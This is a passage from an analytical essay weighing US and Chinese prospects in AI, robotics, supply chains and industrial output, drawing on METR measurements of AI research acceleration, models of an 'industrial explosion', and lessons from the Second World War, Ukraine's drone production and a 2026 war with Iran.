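Gary Wang thinks China did better because the government coordinated the whole system. In 2017 the State Council called for a common way to identify machines and sensors, about ten large industrial software platforms, and 300,000 companies using such platforms by 2020. Wang does not show how many companies met these goals or became more productive as a result. The essay cites an estimate that China uses 12 times as many robots as the United States after adjusting for wages. That estimate predates a revision of China's workforce figures that cut its reported robot density by about two-thirds, so the true ratio is probably much lower.

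### Adoption outside factories

Manufacturing accounts for about a quarter of China's GDP and a tenth of America's. If AI made factories in both countries 10% more productive, total output would rise by 2.5% in China and 1% in the United States. Services account for about 57% of China's economy and 80% of America's, so the same improvement in services would raise output by 5.7% in China and 8% in the United States. A large manufacturing base therefore helps most if AI turns out to be especially useful in factories.

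So far, AI has been best at computer work such as programming, writing and analysis. This favours the United States, which has more of these jobs and leads in applications. Ding's evidence of slow adoption in China is mostly about business software. Few studies directly compare how much office workers in the two countries use AI, so an American lead is likely but unproven.

That lead has not yet clearly made American companies more productive. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares revenue per employee at large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and finds that heavier users of AI do not consistently earn more per employee. Revenue per employee is a crude measure, because a company can raise it by outsourcing work its staff used to do. But the result fits a J-curve in offices as well as factories, with costs coming before benefits.

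### Nearby suppliers and faster design

Engineers rarely get a physical product right the first time. They build a prototype, find its faults, order new parts and try again. An engineer in Shenzhen can get most parts within hours, while one in California may wait weeks for a shipment. A company can try more than 100 designs in a year if each round takes three days, but only 17 if each takes three weeks.

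SemiAnalysis gives the example of GoPro, the Californian camera company, which tried to compete with the drone maker DJI in 2016. DJI's drone was $100 cheaper than GoPro's package of drone and camera, flew 50% longer on a charge and could avoid obstacles. GoPro recalled its drones because some lost power in flight, and it later left the drone market.

This is one case, and DJI had other advantages, including years of experience making drones, which were new to GoPro. SemiAnalysis also only infers how GoPro's design process worked. A better test would compare many similar products whose designers were at different distances from their suppliers.

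Apple's experience suggests that suppliers matter, but that a designer does not have to be Chinese to benefit from Chinese suppliers. According to USCC, Apple placed engineers at more than 1,600 Chinese partners and developed new ways of cutting glass with one of them, Lens Technology. In doing so, it trained suppliers that now work for Huawei and Xiaomi. The United States gets much of the benefit of Chinese productive capacity while trade continues, but could lose that benefit quickly in a conflict.

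Suppliers in one industry can also help start another. USCC notes that electric cars and humanoid robots share batteries, motors, sensors, chips and cooling systems. The Chinese carmakers Xpeng, Chery and GAC have shown working humanoids. This overlap doesn't guarantee success, because carmakers have less experience with robotic hands, balance and the software that controls them.

### Data from working robots

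Language models learned from text that was already on the internet. Robots have no comparable source of movement data, so their developers have to collect much of it themselves. Google once ran 14 robot arms for 3,000 hours to teach them to grasp objects reliably, and the system never left the laboratory. Grant-Chapman and colleagues argue that Chinese companies have a "decisive lead" in gathering data because they have more robots in use. More data would improve the robots, which would increase sales and produce still more data.

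There is much less evidence for this argument than for the one about suppliers. Grant-Chapman and colleagues do not measure the data that Chinese or American companies have collected, and Gary Wang writes only that Chinese vendors "likely" have more. The number of installed robots is a poor measure of useful data. A robot that makes the same weld 5,000 times a day produces 5,000 nearly identical records, which are of little use for training a machine to fold clothes or fit a cable. Factory owners may also refuse to share the data, and foreign companies supplied 45% of the robots that China installed in 2025.

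Data from humanoids and other flexible robots would be more useful, especially when a person guides the robot through varied tasks. China's government is trying to increase the supply of this data. Grant-Chapman and colleagues describe a national centre that encourages companies to pool their data, and the January 2026 plan calls for humanoid training grounds. Developers can also train robots in simulation, which takes a lot of compute. American laboratories will have the advantage if simulation can replace most real-world practice, but China's larger fleet will matter more if it can't.

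Some of the strongest claims come from companies with money at stake. SemiAnalysis, which sells research to investors, predicts that Chinese robots will keep getting cheaper and better in a cycle that other countries can hardly break, and calls its essay a "Call for Action". China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, invests in the robot maker Unitree and bought $17 million worth of humanoids from Unitree and other Chinese companies in 2025. Those orders are weak evidence that ordinary customers want humanoids. The predictions may still be right, but the claim that deployment produces better robots still needs a direct test.

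### Humanoid robots

A humanoid robot could in principle work in factories built for people, without the expensive changes that other robots require. Companies sold about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, according to Grant-Chapman and colleagues, and most came from Chinese makers. Sales of industrial robots were nearly 40 times as high. By December 2026 China had more than 400 humanoid models, which suggests that companies are still looking for a design that sells.

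China does not make every important robot part. Chinese companies dominate magnet production and make about 80% of the world's battery cells. But Japan's Nabtesco supplies nearly 60% of gearboxes for medium and large industrial robots, and another Japanese company, Harmonic Drive, is known for compact, precise ones that suit a humanoid's joints. Servo motors, which can hold an exact position, come from several countries. German companies are strong in grippers.

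Chinese suppliers are replacing some of these imports. According to SemiAnalysis, Leaderdrive, a Chinese competitor of Harmonic Drive, won 90% of the Chinese market for such precision gearboxes within 14 years. SemiAnalysis also says Unitree's G1 humanoid has no American components, which makes it less exposed to American export controls, though not necessarily to Japanese ones.

Avoiding Chinese parts is expensive. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for Tesla's Optimus humanoid would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. SemiAnalysis found a smaller gap for an ordinary robot arm, which costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. But the American-built arm still depends heavily on Chinese parts and materials, so one made without them would cost more.

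The extra $85,000 for an Optimus might not matter much if the robot could do a person's job. If it replaced a worker who cost $60,000 a year, the savings would cover the difference in about 17 months. An American factory would still be at a disadvantage to a Chinese one with cheaper robots, but it could afford to automate, though the supply of magnets might be a bigger obstacle than their price.

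For now, the main limit is what humanoids can do. Grant-Chapman and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the leading Chinese companies were "years away at best" from true autonomy, and that many impressive demonstrations relied on a human pilot. A remotely piloted robot can do dangerous work and record useful training data, but it saves little labour if it needs its own pilot. In December 2026, Global Times published a photograph of dozens of humanoids in a Ningbo factory. According to the caption, they were carrying out training tasks.

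Cheaper machines with wheels or a single arm may also be better for most factory jobs. Chinese companies could switch to them quickly, since many already make both kinds and the parts are similar. American companies could switch too, but they would still get many of the parts from China. Better AI would make either kind of robot more useful, and the country that develops it first could gain a lot even if its robots cost more to build.

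## Models of a race in which AI automates research and production

Factories, refineries and chip plants change slowly, so the present balance between the two countries would normally be a fair guide to the next decade, but not if AI could do the work of researchers and engineers, and then of factory workers. The AI-first thesis depends on both steps. If AI reaches both within a few years, the country with more compute will probably achieve them first. If they take until the late 2030s, China will have had time to learn to make good chips, and other countries to build refineries.

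### How much AI research AI already does

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the longest horizon would reach a working month, or about 160 hours, some nine months later.

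These are mostly software tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing a research direction is probably more like designing a test than fixing a program.

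METR also examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

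In September 2026, OpenAI said its agents did three days' work for every day its human researchers worked, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from the same week, sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, but warns that research has "many potential bottlenecks" and will probably not speed up as much as these measures suggest. In a November sequel, OpenAI reported that agents working alone completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

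The median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. Compute is becoming a source of research labour. Chinese laboratories have models that are only some months behind, so they could automate the same tasks after a similar delay, but they have fewer chips to run the automated researchers.

### From automated research to robots that build robots

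Better research alone would not give a country more steel or drones. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) try to estimate how quickly physical production could follow. They work at Forethought, a research organisation, and call their essay a "rough research note". They use "industrial explosion" to mean a period in which robots and factories build more robots and factories at an accelerating rate.

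These models predict that AI will start to automate production after it has automated research, and that this will go more slowly. AI research happens entirely on computers, and AI can learn how people do it from plenty of records. A company can also run millions of copies of a good model at once after training it, but would need years to build millions of robots even if it had a perfect design.

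In the first of Davidson and Hadshar's three stages, AI directs human workers. People on a building site might wear cameras and microphones while an AI tells each of them what to do next and reorganises the whole site as it learns. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could bring a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. They assume that output doubles because workers become more productive, triples because firms are better run, and doubles again because office workers move into manual jobs after AI takes over their old ones. Together these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round down to ten.

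The factor for workers has some support, since studies of mostly manual jobs find that the very best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average. Firms with well above average productivity produce 1.7 to 3.7 times as much from the same inputs. But these gains overlap, because well-run firms also tend to hire better workers and buy better machines. The last factor of two is a guess, with no data to support it. American factories that adopted AI before 2021 became less productive at first, so the full gain would probably not come quickly.

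If only the United States had the AI, a tenfold gain would raise its yearly manufacturing value added from $2.9 trillion to $29 trillion, about six times China's. Once China had the AI too, it would lead again by the same ratio as before. Producing ten times as much would also require far more materials, many of which come from Chinese refineries.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. It is enough for the factories together to be able to make every part of every machine in them, so no single robot has to be able to copy itself. The third stage would use tiny machines that build things from very small parts. Davidson and Hadshar argue that small things reproduce faster, noting that rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. This stage is the most speculative because it rests on an analogy with animals.

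The number that matters most for a race between countries is how long robots would take to double. Davidson and Hadshar put it at about a year and reach that figure in two ways:

- American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had made nothing but more buildings and equipment, they would have doubled their stock in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could cut that by a factor of two to four.
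- A humanoid that worked day and night at twice the average worker's pace would do about $240,000 worth of work a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Allowing for the expense of building new factories quickly raises this to one or two years, and removing the cost of human planning lowers it to about one.

The first calculation counts the capital in factories but not in the mines, refineries and power stations that supply them, which also have to double. It also omits the wages of the people who now run the factories. The second assumes a humanoid robot that can do any manual job, which nobody can yet build. The essay's appendix gives a less confident estimate than the main text, a doubling time of "a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of industrial robots last doubled in six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times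 doubled about every two years.

Robots should also become cheaper as companies build more of them. Davidson and Hadshar have no reliable data on this for robots, so they use data from other industries to guess that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, a common figure for the economy as a whole, the first three would take a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each. There would be 512 times as many robots after five and a quarter years. This acceleration cannot continue for ever, since the essay's most aggressive extrapolation has the number of robots doubling in less than a second.

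### Physical bottlenecks

Sceptics doubt that cheap thinking would have such large effects. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the argument that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. The substitution formula for lost supplies also applies when one input suddenly becomes abundant. Suppose that thinking accounts for half the cost of a product and physical inputs for the other half. Unlimited thinking at no cost would then at most double output if the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, and would add only 8% if it were 0.1.

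The same formula can describe AI research, where compute is the physical input. According to the AI Futures Project, OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. If labour is therefore a seventh of the cost and the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited free researchers would speed up progress by no more than 17%. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration is hard to reconcile with that limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the estimate rules out the strongest bottleneck views that economists have endorsed. Davidson still thinks a shortage of compute could slow research later, and attributes part of the recent acceleration to new training methods and other changes that made progress easier.

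There is no similar evidence for factories. Davidson and Hadshar argue that raw material shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or mined more. They add that the human body is made of common elements such as carbon and oxygen, so a capable robot need not contain rare ones. This is a good argument about the long run, but substitution took years in most past cases. A leading country whose robots needed dysprosium might lose its lead before it could build them from common elements.

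### What a head start is worth

Suppose one country has eight times as many robots as another, which is close to China's present lead over the United States in yearly installations. If robots double every year in both countries, the country with fewer robots must start doubling three years earlier to catch up, because three doublings multiply its stock by eight. If both start at the same time, but robots double every year in the country with fewer and every two years in the other, it catches up after six years, when its stock has grown 64-fold and the other's has grown eightfold.

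| Years since the leader began | Leader, doubling every year | Rival that starts three years later, doubling every year | Rival that starts at once, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 23 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

American AI models are only months ahead of Chinese ones. If the number of robots doubles every year, a nine-month head start multiplies the leader's stock by only 1.7, and the rival still has nearly five times as many. To close the gap in nine months, the leader's stock would have to double every three months. A short lead in AI therefore overcomes a large deficit in robots only if the lead lengthens or robot production grows much faster than the initial rate Davidson and Hadshar expect.

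Experience could change the result. Suppose growth speeds up after every three doublings, counting from when a country's robots begin to build robots. A leader with a three-year head start would have 64 robots after four and a half years, and its rival 23. But if the speed depends on all the robots a country has ever built, the rival's larger stock counts toward its speed from the start. The two countries would then be level after three years and stay level.

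The calculation also leaves out minerals. Doubling the number of robots takes about twice as many magnets, unless engineers find ways to use fewer, and China makes nearly all of the strongest type. A leading country that still bought them from China could grow only as long as Beijing allowed the exports. Energy might also limit growth, because new factories would compete with data centres for power.

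Copying and theft would also erode the leader's advantage. If the rival could buy a robot and take it apart, hire away an engineer or steal the software, it would not have to repeat the research and would start sooner than the gap in AI suggests. It could also slow the leader by refusing to sell parts, and would have a strong reason to do so once it saw the leader's robots multiplying. On the other hand, the leader's robots might be more productive. If better AI let each American robot do the work of eight Chinese ones, the two countries would start level.

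### The case for compute and the case for applications

*Why America Wins*, a 2025 essay by the AI Futures Project, argues that compute gives the United States an advantage over China. It estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15%, and it expects these shares to stay about the same through 2027. Even if China put two-thirds of its chips into one national project, the project would have 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American company would have 15–20%. Under the formula that converts gaps in compute into time, an advantage of 1.5 to 2 times equals a lead of about three to five months.

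The essay argues that having more scientists would do little to make up for China having fewer chips, because research ideas leak quickly between companies and countries, and researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, multiplying the number of excellent researchers by 1,000 makes progress only 25 times faster, so having two to four times as much talent "barely even registers".

That conclusion is too strong. If the speed of progress rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers, the model's figures imply that four times as many researchers would make progress 1.9 times as fast. If doubling both researchers and compute also doubled the speed, five times as much compute would make progress about 2.4 times as fast. Compute still matters more, but not by much while people do the research. The difference would grow as AI replaced them, because the number of automated researchers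 depends on chips rather than on population.

Faster research could also leave China much further behind in ability, even if it trailed by the same number of months as it does now. At 25 times the present speed, a six-month lead would equal twelve and a half years of progress at today's pace.

The case for applications starts from the possibility that this never happens, or happens late. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the strategy. China would spend about ten years catching up in chips, keep its models within a year or two of America's by smuggling and copying, and meanwhile put AI into robots, drones, weapons and factories. The reasoning is that a slightly worse model that ran a country's factories would be worth more than a better one that only answered questions in a data centre. Alexander's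 account is based mostly on personal conversations rather than Chinese documents, but it is consistent with China's published plans for spreading AI through industry.

Alexander thinks China's plan would fail if American models became superintelligent (far more capable than people) while Chinese models were still a year or two behind. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. But some Chinese developers do want it, or something close. Rhodium Group cites a July 2026 memo in which the founder of Zhipu, a leading Chinese laboratory, recommitted the company to artificial general intelligence.

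### Short timelines and long ones

Many people think the winner depends on when AI automates research. If this happens before about 2030, they expect the United States to win because it has the chips now. If it happens later, they expect China to win because by then it will have its own chips, as well as more electricity and factories. The AI Futures Project agrees. It expected the decisive period to be 2027 and 2028, and thought a strong American lead could last to 2035 if Washington enforced its chip restrictions strictly. If enforcement was weak, it expected a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030.

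The timing is uncertain. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is 2028, but nearly 2,800 AI experts surveyed in 2023 gave, on average, a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. METR's results make 2047 look too late for computer work, but they provide much less evidence about robots.

That difference weakens the argument from timelines, because AI could automate research years before production. AI might automate research in 2028 but take until the late 2030s to automate a refinery. In the years between, the United States could have much better AI while China still made most of the world's robots, batteries and magnets. Whether the United States could turn that lead into a strategic advantage without many factories would depend on what it could do with software alone, such as cyberattacks.

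A short timeline also makes some Chinese chokepoints more powerful. If the contest is over by 2030, the United States won't have time to replace Chinese magnets, since a rare-earth mine begun now would open around 2034. Beijing could therefore delay some American projects when delay mattered most. But AI companies need few magnets for research, so the delays would affect robots more than models.

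Long timelines would give China time to learn to make advanced chips, but they would also give the United States and its partners time to build refineries and power stations. If competitive Chinese chips are at least a decade away, as Dan Wang thinks, time would begin to favour China only well into the 2030s.

Espionage could matter more than either date. Rendall and colleagues note the view that it might make any advantage short-lived. They also criticise a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that the United States should build up a healthy lead and then use part of it to make AI safe. The plan seems to assume that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, an assumption that would be more dangerous the faster AI advanced.

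### Two scenarios for 2035

Rhodium Group imagines two futures for the AI supply chain, "Winning" and "Game Over", and scores each layer on the same four-point scale as its 2026 index. In each pair of numbers in this table, the first is for the G7+ coalition, which includes the United States, and the second is for China.

| Layer | 2026 | "Winning", 2035 | "Game Over", 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.3 / 3.0 | 1.3 / 2.5 | 0.3 / 3.0 |
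| Energy | 1.3 / 1.6 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 0.8 / 2.6 |
| Semiconductors | 3.2 / 0.6 | 3.2 / 0.6 | 2.2 / 1.8 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 / 0.9 | 3.4 / 0.6 | 2.6 / 1.4 |
| AI models | 2.7 / 2.7 | 3.4 / 1.8 | 2.7 / 3.1 |
| Connectivity | 2.3 / 1.7 | 2.6 / 1.4 | 1.7 / 2.3 |
| Connected devices | 1.2 / 2.6 | 1.7 / 1.9 | 0.7 / 2.8 |
| Applications and services | 3.1 / 0.8 | 3.5 / 0.5 | 2.6 / 1.3 |
| Plain average | 2.15 / 1.74 | 2.61 / 1.36 | 1.70 / 2.29 |

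In "Winning", the United States and its partners share a protected market, put high tariffs on China and jointly punish it if it cuts off supplies. Chinese chipmakers lose export customers and never get good enough tools. In "Game Over", the United States quarrels with its partners and trades away its chip restrictions for minerals. China makes a breakthrough equivalent to extreme ultraviolet lithography, and data from its many working robots improves its AI.

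In both of Rhodium Group's scenarios, China leads in raw materials and the G7+ leads in chips and data centres. Even if the coalition succeeded as imagined, it would still be far from self-sufficient. But the scenarios change so many things at once that they can't show which one matters most. For instance, China might make its breakthrough in lithography even if the coalition held together. The advantage from robot data is also an assumption with little evidence behind it.

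Rhodium Group describes the two scenarios as a choice, not as predictions. Neither includes AI that automates research. It lists self-improving AI only as a development to watch, and says it might increase the American advantage in compute. The scenarios are therefore more useful for thinking about policy over a decade of slow AI progress than for testing the AI-first thesis.

### A simulation and a diagram

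Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, simulate the two economies over about 20 years. When AI only helps people work, output levels off in both countries and the United States stays ahead. When AI also produces on its own, American output is still higher, but China's grows faster and might eventually overtake it. In this version, a country's output is the sum of what people and AI produce:

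Y = φ_H · N^α · [(1−ω)R]^(1−α) + φ_A · A^α · [ωR(1+δs)]^(1−α)

N is the number of workers, A is the number of AI agents, and R is the country's capital, of which AI uses a share ω. The two φ terms measure the efficiency of people and of AI, α is labour's share of income, and δs is the gain from improving AI.

China does well in Qian and Liu's model largely because of the starting values. They estimate the number of agents from the number of people who use AI at work, which gives China 150 million agents and the United States 45 million. The formula does not include compute, so a chip shortage cannot limit how many agents China runs in the model.

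The estimate of AI's efficiency is even harder to defend. Qian and Liu calculate what each country would have produced in 2019 at its 2010 level of efficiency, and attribute the rest of its actual output to AI. By their figures, AI produced about 40% of China's GDP and 30% of America's in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released, but most of that output came from ordinary productivity growth.

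In another set of runs, Qian and Liu assume that China is catching up. They hold American AI efficiency fixed for the whole period, while China's rises towards it along a curve fitted to test scores from the end of 2023 and the end of 2024. They also let the number of Chinese agents grow faster each year, because China's yearly robot installations did. China gains a great deal in these runs, but this mostly follows from the assumptions.

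*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) starts from nearly the opposite assumption, that a country's power in AI depends on its total compute. Its model is so far a diagram of causes and effects rather than a simulation. Chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers each limit growth. A country that has plenty of chips but neglects its power supply grows for a while and then stalls, as some American data centres have while waiting for grid connections. Foreign supplies can delay the stall, and a rival can hasten it by attacking or withholding an input.

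Because every input has a limit, Clancy and Naugle expect AI capabilities to follow an S-shaped curve, rising fast at first and then levelling off. This assumption rules out an industrial explosion, at least within the period they consider. They also leave out more efficient models and better lithography, the two most likely ways for China to overcome its shortage of compute.

Their most useful idea is to apply the distinction between capacity and self-sufficiency to compute. Power is a country's total compute, and sovereignty is the share of it that comes from domestic sources. A country with one unit of compute, all of it domestic, would have 100% sovereignty. A country with ten units, six of them domestic, would have 60% sovereignty, but it would still have six times as much compute as the first if every foreign supplier cut it off.

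## Production and AI in war

A lead in factories or AI becomes a strategic advantage only if a country can use it to defeat or deter a rival. People who think production decides wars usually point to the Second World War, when the Allies made about four times as many tanks as the Axis. But countries with smaller economies won most of that war's early battles, which suggests that skill or better technology can outweigh production for a while.

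### The Second World War

The whole-war figures in this table come from Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*, and the 1942 figures come from Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*.

| Weapons produced | Allies, whole war | Axis, whole war | Soviet Union, 1942 | Germany, 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 216,000 | 51,000 | 24,400 | 6,200 |
| Combat aircraft | 370,000 | 144,000 | 21,700 | 11,600 |
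| Artillery and other guns | 1,357,000 | 462,000 | 127,000 | 41,000 |

Harrison attributes the Allied advantage mainly to the size and wealth of the economies before the war. In 1938 the great powers that later fought on the Allied side produced 2.4 times as much as the Axis powers. The ratio fell to 2.0 in 1941, then rose to 3.1 in 1944 and 5.0 in 1945. The 1945 ratio is partly a result of the Allied victory, because the German and Japanese economies were collapsing by then, but the 1938 ratio predates the war.

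The ratio of 2.4 includes the United States and the Soviet Union, which did not fight at first. Britain and France, not counting their empires, together produced only about 18% more than Germany and Austria in 1939, and Germany defeated France in six weeks the next year. Japan had an economy less than a fifth the size of America's when it attacked Pearl Harbor, yet it conquered most of South-East Asia within months. Harrison attributes these victories to surprise, speed and better armies. In both world wars, the attackers planned to win before their enemies could mobilise, so economic strength mattered only after those plans failed.

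Arms output also depends on how much of its economy a country converts to war production. In 1942, after the German invasion, Soviet GDP was about two-thirds of Germany's, but Soviet factories made nearly four times as many tanks. The Soviet government had moved 44% of national output from civilian to military uses in two years and also received Allied aid. Soviet factories mass-produced standard designs, while German firms relied more on craftsmen and kept changing their products. Germany later switched to mass production and built about three times as many tanks and aircraft in 1944 as in 1942, but by then it was fighting on several fronts.

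Self-sufficiency is a poor explanation for who won the Second World War. Each Axis power tried to achieve it by conquest, but poor countries yielded little under occupation. Germany got as much food from France as from all the Soviet territory it occupied, and got more industrial materials from France. Britain depended on imports but mobilised its economy without a major breakdown. The Soviet Union was almost self-sufficient before the war, but the Russian Empire had been too, and its economy disintegrated in the First World War.

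Two world wars are a small sample, and even they include exceptions to the pattern that the side that produces more wins. In World War I, the Central Powers made more artillery than the Allies and lost. In World War II, the atomic bomb gave the United States enormous power, although the country had built only four bombs before Japan surrendered. The bomb is the closest precedent for a technical breakthrough that makes an enemy's stockpiles irrelevant, but it took a huge industrial project to build and came too late to use against Germany.

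### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine tests both production and AI, because the most important weapons are cheap drones that increasingly steer themselves. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn report in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* that drones cause 75–85% of casualties near the front. Most are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an on-board camera. Just Security puts their cost at $300–400 each.

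Ukraine made about 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. The figures for 2026 vary widely because they measure different things:

| What the figure measures | Drones in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian output that Horowitz and colleagues expect | 5–6 million |
| Output planned by Ukraine's defence ministry | 7 million |
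| Capacity of Ukrainian industry to make FPV drones | more than 8 million |
| Capacity of Ukrainian industry if allies paid for everything | up to 20 million |
| Drones Russia is ready to use | 7–9 million |

All of these figures are rough. Tollast (2025), in *Drones*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute, warns that Ukraine's drone industry is so fragmented that one official figure is "probably an indicator rather than a firm number". Ukrainian officials also want foreign investment, so they have a reason to emphasise how much their factories could make. The Russian figure, reported by UNITED24 Media, comes from the European Union's defence commissioner, who was arguing for more European military production. The totals also count a $400 FPV drone the same as one that can hit a refinery hundreds of kilometres away. Litnarovych, in *Russia Could Soon Produce 500 Shahed and Jet Drones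 Daily*, cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia planned to make only 110,000 long-range drones in 2026, including about 60,000 for attacks.

Western output is much lower than Ukraine's, even allowing for large errors in the figures. In 2025 the British Army received 3,000 FPV drones and the American military ordered 10,000. At its 2025 rate, Ukraine would make that many in little more than a day.

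China supplies drone parts to both Ukraine and Russia. According to ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*, Ukraine once imported almost all its drones whole from China but now assembles 99% of them at home, with many imported parts. Horowitz and colleagues say that nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war, and that this share had fallen to about 38% by 2025. They don't explain whether the 38% refers to drones or to the value of their parts. A motor made in Ukraine might also contain Chinese magnets, so the true dependence could be higher. Euromaidan Press' *Moscow boasts of domestic drone production* reports that Russia's long-range attack drones need at least 41 Chinese components.

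Tollast finds that China has tightened Ukraine's access to some parts, including the magnets in drone motors, while more parts flow to Russia. In late 2024, China also cut off batteries to the American drone maker Skydio. Ukraine's drone output still nearly doubled in 2025, and Tollast thinks the limits may not threaten it in the near term. Western countries trying to start mass production without Chinese parts have a harder task, since some alternatives cost up to ten times as much. In this war, China's role as a supplier has affected who can build drones cheaply more than who is winning.

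AI helps mainly when jamming breaks the radio link between a drone and its pilot. With Ukraine's TFL-1 guidance system, a person chooses the target and the drone can finish the attack alone. Some drones avoid jamming without AI by trailing a fibre-optic cable. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, one drone with AI would achieve as much as about five without it. These figures do not come from a controlled test, and results probably vary with the target, the weather and the jamming. Even a twofold gain would have about the same effect as doubling drone production.

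This kind of AI runs on a small chip inside the drone and does not need a frontier model. The country with the best models may therefore gain less from it than the country that can put an adequate model into millions of drones. Drones have helped Ukraine hold off Russia, which has a much larger economy, for years, but so have Western money and weapons, the skill of Ukrainian soldiers and Russian mistakes.

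### The war with Iran

Large AI models and the software around them have had a bigger role in planning. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* also credits AI with shortening the time between finding a target and striking it. Nobody has published an estimate of how many targets planners would have found without AI.

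The speed did not produce a decisive victory. Nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. In July the American commander reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Fast targeting also left people less time to catch errors. On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. News reports attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its investigation.

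Meanwhile, American forces were using up missiles much faster than factories could replace them. *The Iran war drained U.S. missile stocks needed to deter China* (John, 2026) reports that they used about $24 billion worth of seven major munitions in seven weeks. The table gives estimates for three of these munitions from CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, published in May, and its *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*.

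| Munition | Share of stock used | Yearly production in 2026 | Planned yearly capacity | Stock back to prewar level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk cruise missile | about one-third | under 200 | more than 1,000 | late 2030 |
| THAAD missile interceptor | about half | 96 | 400 | end of 2029 |
| Patriot missile interceptor | about half | about 650 | 2,000 | mid-2029 or later |

The US military fired at least 1,000 Tomahawks, equal to nearly 12 years of purchases at the previous decade's average of 86 a year. It also fired more than 1,100 JASSMs, which are air-launched cruise missiles, but CSIS expects that stock to recover within about a year. The Air Force had been buying nearly 500 JASSMs a year, and the factory was already running at full speed. Steady peacetime orders did more for these stocks than emergency money could after the war began.

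The exact sizes of American stocks are secret, so CSIS estimated the dates from public budget documents, production rates and the usual delay between order and delivery. The dates could slip if allies, who normally get half of new Patriots, receive more of the output. They could come sooner if companies expand as quickly as they have promised, though CSIS thinks the problem today is time rather than money.

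Official reviews also point to older causes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *DOD Munitions* (19 November 2026) that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking production and funding to the munitions it needs, and no office in charge of the effort. *GAO Looks at Munitions Shortfall* (CDR Salamander, 2026) notes that Congress had asked for the review before the war. CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* reports that the Army's chief of staff had already expected the interceptor shortage to last into 2030.

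The United States did not run out of weapons against Iran. It still has large stocks of cheap guided bombs, though aircraft have to fly much closer to the target to drop them. Its shortage of some munitions matters more for a war with China. *Munition Inventories* (Park 2026) updated the CSIS estimates on 10 November, by which time some stocks were in good condition but a few were critically short.

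### Missiles and ships in a war over Taiwan

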